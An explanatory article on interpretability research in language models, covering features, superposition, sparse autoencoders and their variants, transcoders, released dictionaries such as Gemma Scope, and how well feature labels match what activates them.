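# Interpretable features and concept steering in large language models

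## What is a feature inside a language model?

A feature is a measurable quantity inside a large language model that researchers propose as the model's representation of a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, French text, or an error in code. The search for features belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal calculations. Engineers design the training process that sets the model's billions of numerical weights, but they don't write the calculations by hand or need to know how the weights work. A feature with a reliable label would let an outsider follow part of the calculation. It would also give the outsider something to adjust, because researchers can raise or lower the quantity while the model runs and observe the effect on the text, a technique called steering.

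In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) extracted up to 34 million candidate features from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. One became active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures. Whether this means that "the model has a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge" depends on how one interprets that sentence, and explaining the possible interpretations requires some technical background.

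### How a transformer processes text

Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. The model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To write a paragraph, the software repeatedly picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

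A language model's activations are the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. They change with every input, unlike the weights, which stay fixed once training ends.

At each token position the model keeps one list of numbers, typically thousands long, called the residual stream. Each layer reads the current list, computes something from it and adds the result back, so the stream at any depth is a running sum of what the earlier layers have added. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, distinguish the roles of two kinds of layer. Attention layers carry information from one position to another, so the stream at the word "bank" can reflect an earlier "river". MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process each position separately and hold about two thirds of the model's weights.

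An MLP layer consists of neurons. In the simplest design, a neuron multiplies each number in the residual stream by a separate fixed weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total through a simple function. One common function, the ReLU, replaces a negative total with zero and leaves a positive one unchanged. The function's output is the neuron's activation. The neuron then multiplies a second list of fixed weights by that activation and adds the result to the stream. It therefore has an input side, which determines when it fires, and an output side, which determines what it adds to the stream.

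### Concepts as directions

A pair of numbers describes an arrow on paper. For example, (3, 4) runs three units to the right and four units up. A list of four thousand numbers describes an arrow in a space with four thousand axes, and the arithmetic is the same. Treating a concept as a direction means choosing one arrow of length 1 in that space and measuring the concept's strength by how far the activations extend along it.

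The dot product measures that extent by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. With activations of (3, 4), the direction (0.6, 0.8) gives a strong reading, 1.8 + 3.2 = 5, while the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6) gives 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. Much of steering consists of adding a multiple of a direction to the activations. Adding twice the direction (0.6, 0.8), for example, raises the reading along it by exactly 2 and leaves the reading along the perpendicular direction unchanged.

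An early sign that networks might store concepts in this way came from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for whole words. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result close to the list for "queen", as though the embedding space had one direction for gender and another for royalty.

The linear representation hypothesis generalises from such cases. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, split it into two parts. The first is decomposability: one can describe a network's activations in terms of features that make sense independently of one another. The second is linearity: each feature corresponds to a direction. Together they amount to a formula,

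x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

in which x is the list of activations, b a constant offset, each d a feature direction and each f the strength of that feature on the current input. The word "linear" covers less than it may seem to. The calculation that leads from a text to the value of f₁ can be as convoluted as one likes, and for a concept such as sarcasm it must be. Only the last step, in which the strengths combine into activations, is plain addition.

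There is a good engineering reason to expect features to be represented linearly. A neuron starts by computing a weighted sum, which is a dot product, so the next layer can read any quantity stored along a direction in a single step. Recovering a quantity stored in a nonlinear form would take several layers. This makes linear storage convenient for a network, but it doesn't show that every concept is stored that way. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a weak version of the hypothesis, that some concepts have linear representations, from a strong version, that all of them do. Steering supports the weak version, and so does the success of probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a labelled concept from the activations. The strong version has turned out to be false for some models. Researchers have also had to drop the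 early assumption that every feature occupies just one dimension.

### More features than dimensions

A space with a thousand dimensions has at most a thousand mutually perpendicular directions. If each feature needed its own perpendicular direction, a model could represent only as many features as its residual stream has dimensions, which seems far too few for all the people, places, idioms and programming errors that models evidently handle. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks get around this limit by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. For any fixed tolerance, the number of such directions that fit into a space grows exponentially with its number of dimensions.

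A simple example represents three features, A, B and C, as arrows of length 1 from the centre of a clock face. A points to twelve o'clock, B to four and C to eight, so the arrows are 120 degrees apart and the dot product of any two is −0.5. If A is active at strength 1 and the others are off, the reading along A is correctly 1, but the readings along B and C are both −0.5 even though neither feature is present. These false readings are called interference. Here a ReLU removes them by setting negative readings to zero, which leaves the correct values of 1, 0 and 0.

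The readings become inaccurate when features are active together. With A and B both active at strength 1, their arrows add up to one arrow pointing at two o'clock, and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features appear at half their true strength. With all three active, the arrows cancel, and the activations are the same as if no feature were active. The scheme is therefore useful only if features are sparse, meaning that each is off most of the time. Suppose that each of the three is active on one input in a hundred, independently of the others. Two or more are then active together on about three inputs in ten thousand, which may well be an acceptable error rate in exchange for a third feature. Elhage and colleagues also measure how much room each feature gets by dividing 1 by the sum of its squared overlaps, including its overlap with itself: 1 / (1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔. Each feature gets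 two thirds of a dimension, so the three together fill the two dimensions exactly.

Networks can learn to store more features than they have dimensions. Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to compress five artificial features of unequal importance into two numbers and then reconstruct them. When the features were active all the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was off 80 per cent of the time, the network stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Networks without the ReLU never stored more features than they had dimensions, because they could not filter out the interference between features.

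This establishes that superposition can arise from ordinary training, but not how much of it large language models contain. The experimenters called it very unclear what carries over to real networks. Gurnee and colleagues found some evidence of superposition in seven language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. In the early layers, they found neurons that each fired on many unrelated word sequences, while small groups of these neurons together identified a particular compound such as "social security". Even so, Sharkey and colleagues leave open whether superposition is a true account of networks or only a useful way of working with them.

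### Why researchers looked beyond neurons

Single neurons in an MLP layer are an obvious place to look for features, because the ReLU or its equivalent acts on each neuron separately. This gives training an incentive to align features with neurons, but doesn't guarantee that it will. Elhage and colleagues call axes that are singled out in this way a privileged basis. The axes of the residual stream have no such status, because one could rotate the whole space and adjust the weights to compensate without changing the model's behavior.

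Features often seem not to line up with individual neurons. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues spent thousands of hours studying the neurons of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, and reported in *Zoom In* (2020) that many made sense, including detectors for curves and for dog heads. They also found one neuron that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They considered and rejected the idea that it was detecting some subtle visual property shared by cats and cars. Images generated to excite the neuron as strongly as possible showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car bodywork. It became the standard example of a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to several apparently unrelated things. This reading is now disputed. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field, Cammarata included, had misread the classic examples.

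Some neurons in language models looked even harder to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that fires on Korean text, web requests, English dialogue and academic citations. Such neurons make it hard to trace a calculation from layer to layer. Olah and colleagues pointed out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which nobody can consider separately.

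Superposition offered an explanation for why a single neuron takes part in several features. A layer with more features than neurons cannot have a separate neuron for each feature, so it must represent features as directions that span many neurons. On this view, the right units are directions rather than neurons. Researchers therefore built tools to search for these directions, chiefly the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a long list of candidate directions from the first network's activations.

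The explanation is plausible, but polysemantic neurons do not prove it, because they can form without any superposition. In an example from Bricken and colleagues, a model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common features, A to D, that never occur together and that each call for a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model is certain of the next token when it sees A and has to guess among three tokens otherwise. Its average loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce, is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favors the neuron with two meanings, because some information about every feature lowers the loss more than exact information about one. No hidden set of directions exists that would separate those meanings.

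### Four claims about "a feature for X"

The word "feature" has never had an agreed definition. Gurnee and colleagues use it for a property of the input that most people would recognise. Elhage and colleagues worked with a different idea, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and they conceded that this was slightly circular. Their reason for not insisting on human recognition was that a network might discover something people do not yet understand, such as a chemical structure that matters for protein folding. In practice the same word often serves both for a property of the text and for a quantity in the network. That is harmless until someone needs to know whether the quantity tracks the property. The sentence "the model has a feature for X" can then make any of four claims:

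1. When the feature is active, X is present.
2. When X is present, the feature is active.
3. Changing the feature changes the model's behaviour with respect to X.
4. The model relies on the feature in ordinary use, when nobody is intervening.

A feature's specificity is the share of its activations that fit its label, and its sensitivity is the share of tokens fitting the label that activate it (statisticians call these precision and recall). A feature can do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose a sample of 100,000 tokens contains 1,000 French ones, and a feature is active on 200 tokens, 190 of them French. Its specificity is 95 per cent, so anyone who browses the examples that activate it will see French nearly every time and label it a French feature. Yet its sensitivity is only 19 per cent, perhaps because it responds only to French nouns. Gurnee and colleagues read high specificity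 with low sensitivity as a hint that the label is too broad. The opposite pattern suggests that the label is too narrow or that the unit has several meanings.

Both figures also depend on what the sample contains. A sample for testing a supposed feature for politicians needs to include texts about people who are not politicians, or a feature for people in general would pass. It also needs political texts that name no politician, or a feature for politics would pass.

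Neither figure shows that the feature affects the model's output. A fuel gauge tracks the fuel in the tank, but pushing the needle to "full" will not take the car any further. To support the claim about behaviour, a researcher has to raise and lower the feature and check whether the output changes as expected from the label. Bricken and colleagues include this match between what activates a feature and what the feature causes among their conditions for a useful decomposition.

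Showing that a model relies on a feature in ordinary use takes further evidence, because a large enough push along a direction may change the model's output even if the model normally produces that behaviour by another route. One source of evidence is ablation, which means setting the feature to zero or to its average on ordinary inputs and measuring what gets worse. Ablation can mislead, since removing a feature may change little if other parts of the model carry the same information. Another source is tracing connections, as when Olah and colleagues supported their account of the curve detectors in InceptionV1 partly by showing that later neurons for circles and spirals take input from them in the expected way.

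The differences between these claims matter most for the concepts people worry about. Templeton and colleagues found features related to deception in Claude 3 Sonnet, but cautioned that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different. A feature that is active whenever a text concerns deceit would satisfy the first two claims, but it would be just as active while the model summarised a detective novel.

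## How does a sparse autoencoder find features?

In the formula x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, a researcher can record the activations x but has to discover the directions (d₁, d₂, …) and how strongly each is present (f₁, f₂, …). Mathematicians call this problem dictionary learning. The dictionary is the list of directions, and the goal is to write each x using only a few of them.

Recovering the strengths is hard even when the directions are known. With 100,000 directions in a space of 4,000 dimensions, infinitely many combinations add up to the same x, so we need the added requirement that almost all strengths be zero to narrow them down. Finding the sparsest combination exactly is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it quickly in every case. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) computes an approximation in one pass of simple arithmetic. Bricken and colleagues tried several classical methods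 before choosing the SAE because it can train on billions of examples and because its power is limited. A stronger method might find features that the language model itself cannot access, whereas an SAE has about the same power as one of the model's MLP layers.

### From activations to features

The first step in training an SAE is to run the language model over a large body of text and save its activations at one chosen point, one list per token. The language model's weights stay fixed throughout. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2024 account of an SAE for Meta's Llama-3-8B, describes shuffling the saved activations so that no training batch consists of neighbouring words from one document. Goodfire got better features for chat from an SAE trained on a million chatbot conversations than from one trained on web pages, perhaps because many of the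 relevant features are active only on the special tokens that mark out a conversation.

The encoder then computes a strength for every feature in the dictionary:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

Each feature has its own list of encoder weights, eᵢ, and its own constant, cᵢ. Because of the ReLU, a negative cᵢ works as a hurdle that weak readings fail to clear. From these strengths the decoder builds a reconstruction of the activations, written x̂:

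x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Every feature thus has two lists of numbers, one for detecting it and one for writing it back. The second is the feature direction.

Training adjusts all these numbers to make a single quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + f₃‖d₃‖ + …)

The double bars stand for the length of an arrow. The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases in proportion to the strength of each active feature, and λ sets how strongly the penalty counts. The software calculates how a small change to each weight would alter the average loss over a batch of activations, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that loss, and moves on to the next batch. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) recommends about 200,000 such steps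 with up to 4,096 activations in each, or some 800 million in total. Neither term of the loss measures meaning, and nobody supplies a list of concepts. The method relies on the uncertain assumption that a description with few active parts will have parts that people can understand.

The penalty includes the lengths ‖dᵢ‖ so that training cannot reduce it merely by rescaling features. Suppose a feature has strength 1 and a direction of length 1. Dividing its encoder weights and constant by 100 and multiplying its direction by 100 leaves the reconstruction unchanged, since 0.01 × 100 = 1. A penalty on strength alone would fall from λ to λ/100, and training could push it towards zero in this way without switching off any feature. With the length included, the penalty stays at λ × 0.01 × 100 = λ. Bricken and colleagues had prevented the problem by fixing every direction at length 1. The Anthropic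 team later let the lengths vary and included them in the penalty, which it considered the most important change to its training method. After training, one can rescale each direction to length 1 and adjust the feature's strength to match.

No single value of λ is correct, because a higher value describes each token with fewer features, which makes the description easier to read but leaves more out. When Anthropic raised λ from 2 to 10 in a four-layer test model, the average number of active features per token fell from 82 to 9, and the normalised reconstruction error rose from 0.10 to 0.25.

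### A worked example

In this example, the decoder's directions are again the three arrows on the clock face, each of length 1 and 120 degrees from the next: d₁ = (0, 1), d₂ = (0.87, −0.5) and d₃ = (−0.87, −0.5). All constants are zero. The encoder is the transposed decoder, so each feature's encoder weights are the same numbers as its direction. The encoder's dot products are then the readings along the three arrows.

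| Input | Readings | After the ReLU | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2d₁ | 2, −1, −1 | 2, 0, 0 | 2d₁ (exact) |
| d₁ + d₂ | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5d₁ + 0.5d₂ (half size) |
| 3d₁ + d₂ | 2.5, −0.5, −2 | 2.5, 0, 0 | 2.5d₁ (d₂ lost) |

The autoencoder recovers a feature that occurs alone at its exact strength, but when two equally strong features occur together, it recovers each at half strength. If one of two co-occurring features is at most half as strong as the other, the autoencoder omits the weaker one from its description.

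Better encoder weights can't fix this error. To measure the first feature correctly when it occurs with either of the others, e₁ would have to be perpendicular to both d₂ and d₃. But the three arrows add up to zero, so d₁ = −(d₂ + d₃), and such an e₁ would also be perpendicular to d₁ and always give zero. The error comes from the quick encoder, not the dictionary. A slower search would find that one part d₁ and one part d₂ is the only way to make the second input from at most two features with no negative strengths. In a space with thousands of dimensions, most overlaps are much smaller than in this plane, so a typical pair causes much less error, but the errors from many active features can add up.

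The directions an SAE learns also depend on which features often occur together. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of colours and shapes, where an SAE may learn one feature for red triangles instead of separate features for red and for triangles. The penalty favours the merged feature. If the red and triangle directions are perpendicular and of length 1, using both at strength 1 gives a penalty of 2λ. Their sum has length √2, so a single feature in that direction gives the same reconstruction with a penalty of about 1.41λ. An SAE's dictionary therefore reflects which concepts occur together in the training text as well as which ones the language model represents separately.

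### The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues showed that the method worked on a one-layer model with 512 neurons. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues showed that it also worked on a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. They applied it to the residual stream at the middle layer, partly because the stream is smaller than an MLP layer and so requires less compute, and partly because they expected to find abstract features there.

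"Scaling Monosemanticity" describes three dictionaries, with 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 features. In each, on average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. This means the squared error was at most 35 per cent of the error from always guessing the average activations. Whether sparse autoencoders find the model's own building blocks depends partly on what the unexplained part contains.

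The team counted a feature as dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. In the smallest dictionary 2 per cent of features were dead, compared with 35 per cent in the middle one and 65 per cent in the largest. The largest dictionary was eight times the size of the middle one but had roughly four times as many live features, about 12 million.

To decide how large to make the dictionaries, the team fitted scaling laws, curves that predict the result of a large training run from smaller ones. The compute needed for training grows with the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps. Over the range they tested, the loss followed a rough power law, so each doubling of compute cut the loss by about the same percentage. The best way to use more compute was to increase both features and steps, with features growing somewhat faster. The rarer a concept was in the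 text, the larger the dictionary had to be before the concept got its own feature.

A month later OpenAI published a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) found that the number of training tokens needed grows as the number of features raised to the power of about 0.65, so ten times as many features require about 4.5 times as many tokens. Larger language models also needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error. The team had more success preventing dead features, by initialising the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a second loss term that trains dead features to predict the error left by the live ones. Up to 90 per cent of features died in trials without such measures, but only 7 per cent did in the GPT-4 dictionary.

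### What the newer designs fix

The sparsity penalty has a side effect called shrinkage, which makes the SAE underestimate feature strengths. Suppose one feature is active, with a direction of length 1 and a true strength of s, and the SAE estimates its strength as f. The loss is then (s − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = s − λ/2, so the estimate is too low by λ/2. Gao and colleagues avoided this by dropping the penalty. Their TopK SAE keeps the k largest strengths on each token, sets the rest to zero and trains on reconstruction error alone. This also lets the experimenter set the number of active features directly, instead of searching for a λ that produces it. Anthropic repeated the comparison between TopK and the sparsity penalty and confirmed that TopK gave a significant benefit.

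TopK's weakness is that it gives every token the same number of features, whether the token is a comma or a technical term. A variant called BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so some tokens can use more than k features and others fewer.

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) note in *Jumping Ahead* that a ReLU determines both whether a feature is active and how strongly. Suppose a feature's reading is 2 when its concept is present and 0.3 when it is absent. A plain ReLU keeps the 0.3, which is a false positive. Lowering the constant by 0.3 removes it, but also reduces the correct 2 to 1.7. Their JumpReLU gives each feature its own threshold. Readings below the threshold become zero and readings above it stay the same, so the 0.3 can be removed without changing the 2. They also change the penalty to λ times the number of active features. This penalty doesn't depend on how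 strong the features are, which removes the pressure towards shrinkage.

A threshold is hard to train because a tiny change to it usually leaves the number of active features unchanged, so training has no slope to follow. The team solved this by estimating the slope of the average loss from the readings close to the threshold. On Google's Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU reconstructions were at least as accurate as TopK's for the same number of active features, and often slightly better. Both designs produce a few features that are hard to interpret and are active on more than a tenth of all tokens. Neither design helps with d₁ + d₂ on the clock face, where both features still read 0.5.

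Matryoshka SAEs deal with a distortion called feature absorption, which gets worse as dictionaries grow. In a small model trained on children's stories, Bussmann and colleagues found a feature that was active on "she", "her", "girl" and female names. In a larger dictionary for the same model, the matching feature was active on all of these except "Lily", because a new feature specific to "Lily" was active instead. This happens because the sparsity penalty is lower when one feature covers both "Lily" and "female" than when two features are active. Anyone who used the general feature to detect female words would therefore miss every instance of "Lily".

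The remedy takes its name from Russian nesting dolls. A Matryoshka SAE puts its features in a fixed order and adds up the errors of several reconstructions:

L = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + ‖x − x̂₃‖² + …

Here x̂₁ uses only the first group of features, x̂₂ adds more, and the last reconstruction uses the whole dictionary. If the "Lily" feature comes late in the order, the smaller dictionaries have to reconstruct "Lily" without it, so the general feature has to stay active. On Gemma 2 2B, this method reduced both absorption and the merging of separate concepts, but made reconstructions slightly less accurate. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the method is only a partial solution.

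All these designs work on one token at a time, which is awkward for studying conversations. A reply of 1,000 tokens with 128 active features on each gives 128,000 feature strengths to examine, many for features related to grammar or particular words. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) averaged the activations over each turn (one complete message from the user or the assistant) and trained an ordinary SAE on the averages. The same reply then gives 128 strengths. Averaging smooths out what changes from word to word and keeps what persists, such as the topic or tone.

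In one example, the open model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct gives 95 as the highest number below 100 without the digit 9, when the correct answer is 88. The most active features of an ordinary (per-token) SAE concerned digits and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged SAE had an active feature for incorrect answers to such puzzles. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a language model acting as judge preferred the turn-averaged features as a complete description of a turn 77 per cent of the time. Per-token features were better for identifying which of ten turns a list of features came from. The judge picked the right turn 95 per cent of the time with per-token features and 74 per cent with turn-averaged ones. Turn-averaged SAEs also don't work on single tokens, where their reconstruction error was larger than that of guessing all zeros.

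### Transcoders

An SAE describes the activations at one point in the model, but not how the model computed them. A transcoder is a sparse stand-in for an MLP layer. It takes the activations x that enter the layer and predicts what the layer will add to the residual stream:

MLP(x) ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

The encoder computes the strengths from x as before. Training differs only in the target, which is the layer's output instead of its input.

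Transcoders make it easier to trace how one feature affects another. With SAEs on either side of an MLP layer, the path between two features runs through all of the layer's neurons, each with its own nonlinear function. A transcoder replaces those neurons, so a feature with strength f and direction d adds f × (e · d) to the reading of a later feature with encoder weights e, apart from a rescaling step and any effect carried by the attention layers. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025) describes two extensions. A skip transcoder adds a linear function of x to the prediction, so the features need to cover only the nonlinear part of the layer's behaviour. A cross-layer transcoder covers all the model's MLP layers together, for cases where the model builds up one feature over several layers and separate transcoders would list it again at each. In the paper's tests, both changes reduced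 the number of features needed to account for a prediction.

### Which dictionaries are publicly available?

Most university groups can't afford to train a dictionary for every layer of a model, so Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, released JumpReLU SAEs for all layers of two Gemma 2 models. Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion weights, in both the base and chat versions. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports that producing it involved storing about 110 petabytes of data.

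Gemma Scope 2 includes SAEs and transcoders for every layer, but cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models. Its dictionaries contain from about 16,000 to a million features, with a target of 10 to 150 active features per token. The SAEs combine JumpReLU with Matryoshka training, and an extra penalty on very frequent features eliminated all features active on more than a tenth of tokens. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends a dictionary of about 262,000 features, with 30 to 60 active per token, for finding features connected to a behaviour.

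*Qwen-Scope* (2026), a newer collection from Alibaba's Qwen team, provides TopK SAEs for every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. Each SAE has 32,000 to 128,000 features, with either 50 or 100 active per token and almost none dead. The collection covers only the residual stream, but other groups have published transcoders for Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, and cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) uses all of these transcoders.

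### How does a feature get its name?

Training produces features with numbers but no names. Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, which is how they identified number 31,164,353 in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary as the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Millions of features are too many to label by hand, so researchers have a language model do it, a procedure called automated labelling.

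Goodfire first collects passages that activate the feature, each consisting of the active token and the text before it. The passages cover the full range of activation strengths. Claude reads them and writes a label describing what they have in common. To score the label, Goodfire gives it to a language model with two passages, only one of which activates the feature, and the model has to identify that one. The score is the share of correct answers, so a worthless label would get about 50 per cent. Because a vague label can pass this test, Goodfire also runs a harder one. It finds the ten features with the most similar labels, and the language model has to pick the one true example from a set of four.

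Other teams vary the labelling method. Der and colleagues show Claude only the 25 examples that activate the feature most strongly. McDougall and colleagues also include passages on which the feature is inactive, to show the labelling model what the label should exclude. They then test the label by having a model sort shuffled passages into active and inactive.

A label made in this way is a hypothesis about what activates the feature. It isn't based on evidence of how the feature affects the model's output, and its score depends on which passages the test includes. Goodfire found that the procedure worked poorly for many of the most influential features, which are often active on punctuation or on special tokens at turning points in a reply. Claude tended to label these as features for the punctuation mark itself, but they mattered because of the information they stored about the preceding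 text. Goodfire suggested basing labels partly on experiments that raise or remove the feature.

Researchers who have a concept in mind can search for its features without labels. They collect one set of texts that shows the concept and another that does not, run both through the SAE and pick the features whose average strength differs most between the two. *Qwen-Scope* calls this the contrastive method. It quickly finds candidates for steering, but if the sets also differ in other ways, such as length or topic, the search will pick up features for those differences too.

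## Do features respond to the concepts they are named after?

Researchers can check how often a feature's activations fit its name (specificity) more easily than how often the concept activates the feature (sensitivity). To check specificity, they can run the model over a large body of text, collect the passages that activate the feature and judge whether they fit the name.

Templeton and colleagues did this for four features of Claude 3 Sonnet, which they had named after the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, popular tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. They drew about 1,000 activations of each feature from the SAE's training text and had another model, Claude 3 Opus, score how well the name fitted the text:

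- **0:** The name has nothing to do with the text.
- **1:** The name relates to the wider passage but not to the words near the active token, or relates only vaguely.
- **2:** The name relates loosely to the active token, or relates to the words around it.
- **3:** The name fits the active text exactly.

The text matched the features' names very well where the features were strongly active, but the scores fell as the activations got weaker. The team chose these four features because their meanings are easy to judge, so the result shows that highly specific features exist but not how common they are.

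### Two well-tested features

The Golden Gate Bridge feature responds to the bridge even without its English name. It is active on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, and in each case its average activation was the highest of any feature in the dictionary. It is also active on images of the bridge, even though the SAE's training data contained only text. It activates more weakly on similar bridges, other monuments and other San Francisco landmarks.

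The team worked out what the code-error feature represents by testing rival explanations. They first saw it active on a Python program that contained a misspelled variable, "rihgt". It was also active on the same bug in C and Scheme, so it is not specific to Python. It was inactive when "rihgt" appeared in walking directions written in English, so it is not a general feature for typos. It was active on a division by zero and on a request to repeat a message −1 times, so it does not need a misspelling. The team concluded that it represents a broad variety of errors in code. They did not show that it covers every kind, and they suspect that many other features represent particular kinds of error.

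### What do the weak activations mean?

Critics of the paper objected to naming a feature after its strongest examples, because weak activations greatly outnumber strong ones. On their reading of the paper's own scores, the median activation of the Golden Gate Bridge feature occurs on text irrelevant to the bridge. The paper's charts make this easy to miss because they show the scores at each level of strength, which gives the rare strong activations as much room as the common weak ones. If the critics are right, the name fits the feature's strongest activations but is wrong most of the times it fires. The name would then mislead anyone who reads a list of active features as a summary of what the model is processing, or who switches the feature off expecting only text about the bridge to change.

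Templeton and colleagues had anticipated this point, but they were not too concerned about weak activations because the largest activations have the most impact on the model's behaviour. A feature's contribution to the reconstructed activations is proportional to its strength, which gives their view some support, although weak activations can still add up.

Suppose a feature named after the bridge is active on 1,000 tokens. Its strength is 10 on the 50 tokens that are about the bridge and 1 on the 950 that are not. The name fits 5 per cent of the activations if they all have equal weight. It fits 34 per cent (500 out of 1,450) if they are weighted by strength, and 84 per cent (5,000 out of 5,950) if they are weighted by squared strength, as in the reconstruction error. The same feature can therefore look badly or well named depending on the weighting. One of the tests on Anthropic's research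 site, the Transformer Circuits Thread, weights each example by strength, which favours features that are easy to interpret when strongly active.

The experimental evidence for the reply is indirect. Templeton and colleagues observed that setting weak activations to zero can make features more specific without adding much to the reconstruction error. This suggests that weak activations carry little information, but even a small increase in reconstruction error could still change the model's behaviour a lot.

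Another of their experiments shows that how strongly a feature activates can be a poor guide to how much it affects the output. They gave Sonnet the text *John says, "I want to be alone right now." John feels* and switched off features one at a time to measure their effect on the answer "sad". The two most influential were a feature for wanting to be alone and a feature for sadness. The feature for wanting to be alone also ranked first by average strength, excluding features for the start of the text, but the next in that ranking were features for the words "be" and "alone". This experiment compares different features, not strong and weak activations of the same one. A direct test of the reply would remove only a feature's weak activations and measure how the output changes.

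*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) gives evidence on whether weak activations mean anything. It used puzzles with five short passages, in which the solver had to find the one that did not activate a feature among four that activated it at similar strengths. Guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time. The researchers solved the puzzles themselves for 56 features of a small model, SmolLM2 135M, and were right 65 per cent of the time overall and 78 per cent for the strongest activations. Accuracy was lower for weak activations but still well above chance, so passages that activated a feature weakly usually had something recognisable in common.

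Passages that activate a feature weakly may have something different in common from those that activate it strongly. In a second version of the puzzle, all five passages activate the feature, but one activates it at a different strength, and the solver must find that one. If a feature meant the same thing at every strength, the solver could only guess, and would be right about 20 per cent of the time. When four passages came from the strongest tenth of activations and one from the weakest tenth, Llama 3.1 70B found the odd one out 51 per cent of the time. Paulo and Belrose concluded that most of the features cannot be simple on/off signals with a single meaning.

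The objection therefore applies to the name but not to the whole feature. "Golden Gate Bridge" describes the strong activations well. The weak ones seem to represent a looser category of landmarks and bridges, and a weak activation alone is poor evidence that a text is about the bridge.

### How often do features miss their concept?

Measuring sensitivity requires a sample of texts that contain the concept, chosen without looking at the feature. Such a sample is hard to get because a language model asked to write the texts may produce only the most typical cases, and a search through ordinary text may find too few examples of a rare concept. The results are also ambiguous, because when a feature is inactive on a text that contains the concept, either the feature is unreliable or its name is too broad.

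Nicholas Turner, Adam Jermyn and Joshua Batson of Anthropic tried the search in July 2024 and described it on the Transformer Circuits Thread. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate how relevant each concept was to each of 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens, on a scale from 0 to 10. These 20 million tokens contained too little about the Golden Gate Bridge to test that feature. For the other three, they looked at the snippets rated most relevant and counted a feature as active if it fired on any token in the snippet.

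Despite this generous rule, the features were inactive on most of the relevant snippets. The brain sciences feature missed a passage about the regrowth of nerve fibres, which Claude had rated 10, and the tourist attractions feature missed a description of Angkor Wat. Other features in the dictionary were more sensitive but often less specific. The one active on the most brain science snippets seemed to represent experimental methods in studies of people. The team also found features that were active on some of the missed snippets, such as one active near the word "brain", and suggested that several features may represent a broad topic together. But they could not account for every clear instance of a concept in this way.

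Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoided the problem of broad names by not using names. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activate a feature and asked for ten new texts like them. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. They tested a dictionary of a million features for Gemma 2 2B and found 1,347 features whose automated labels had high scores. Of these, 82 (6 per cent) were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth.

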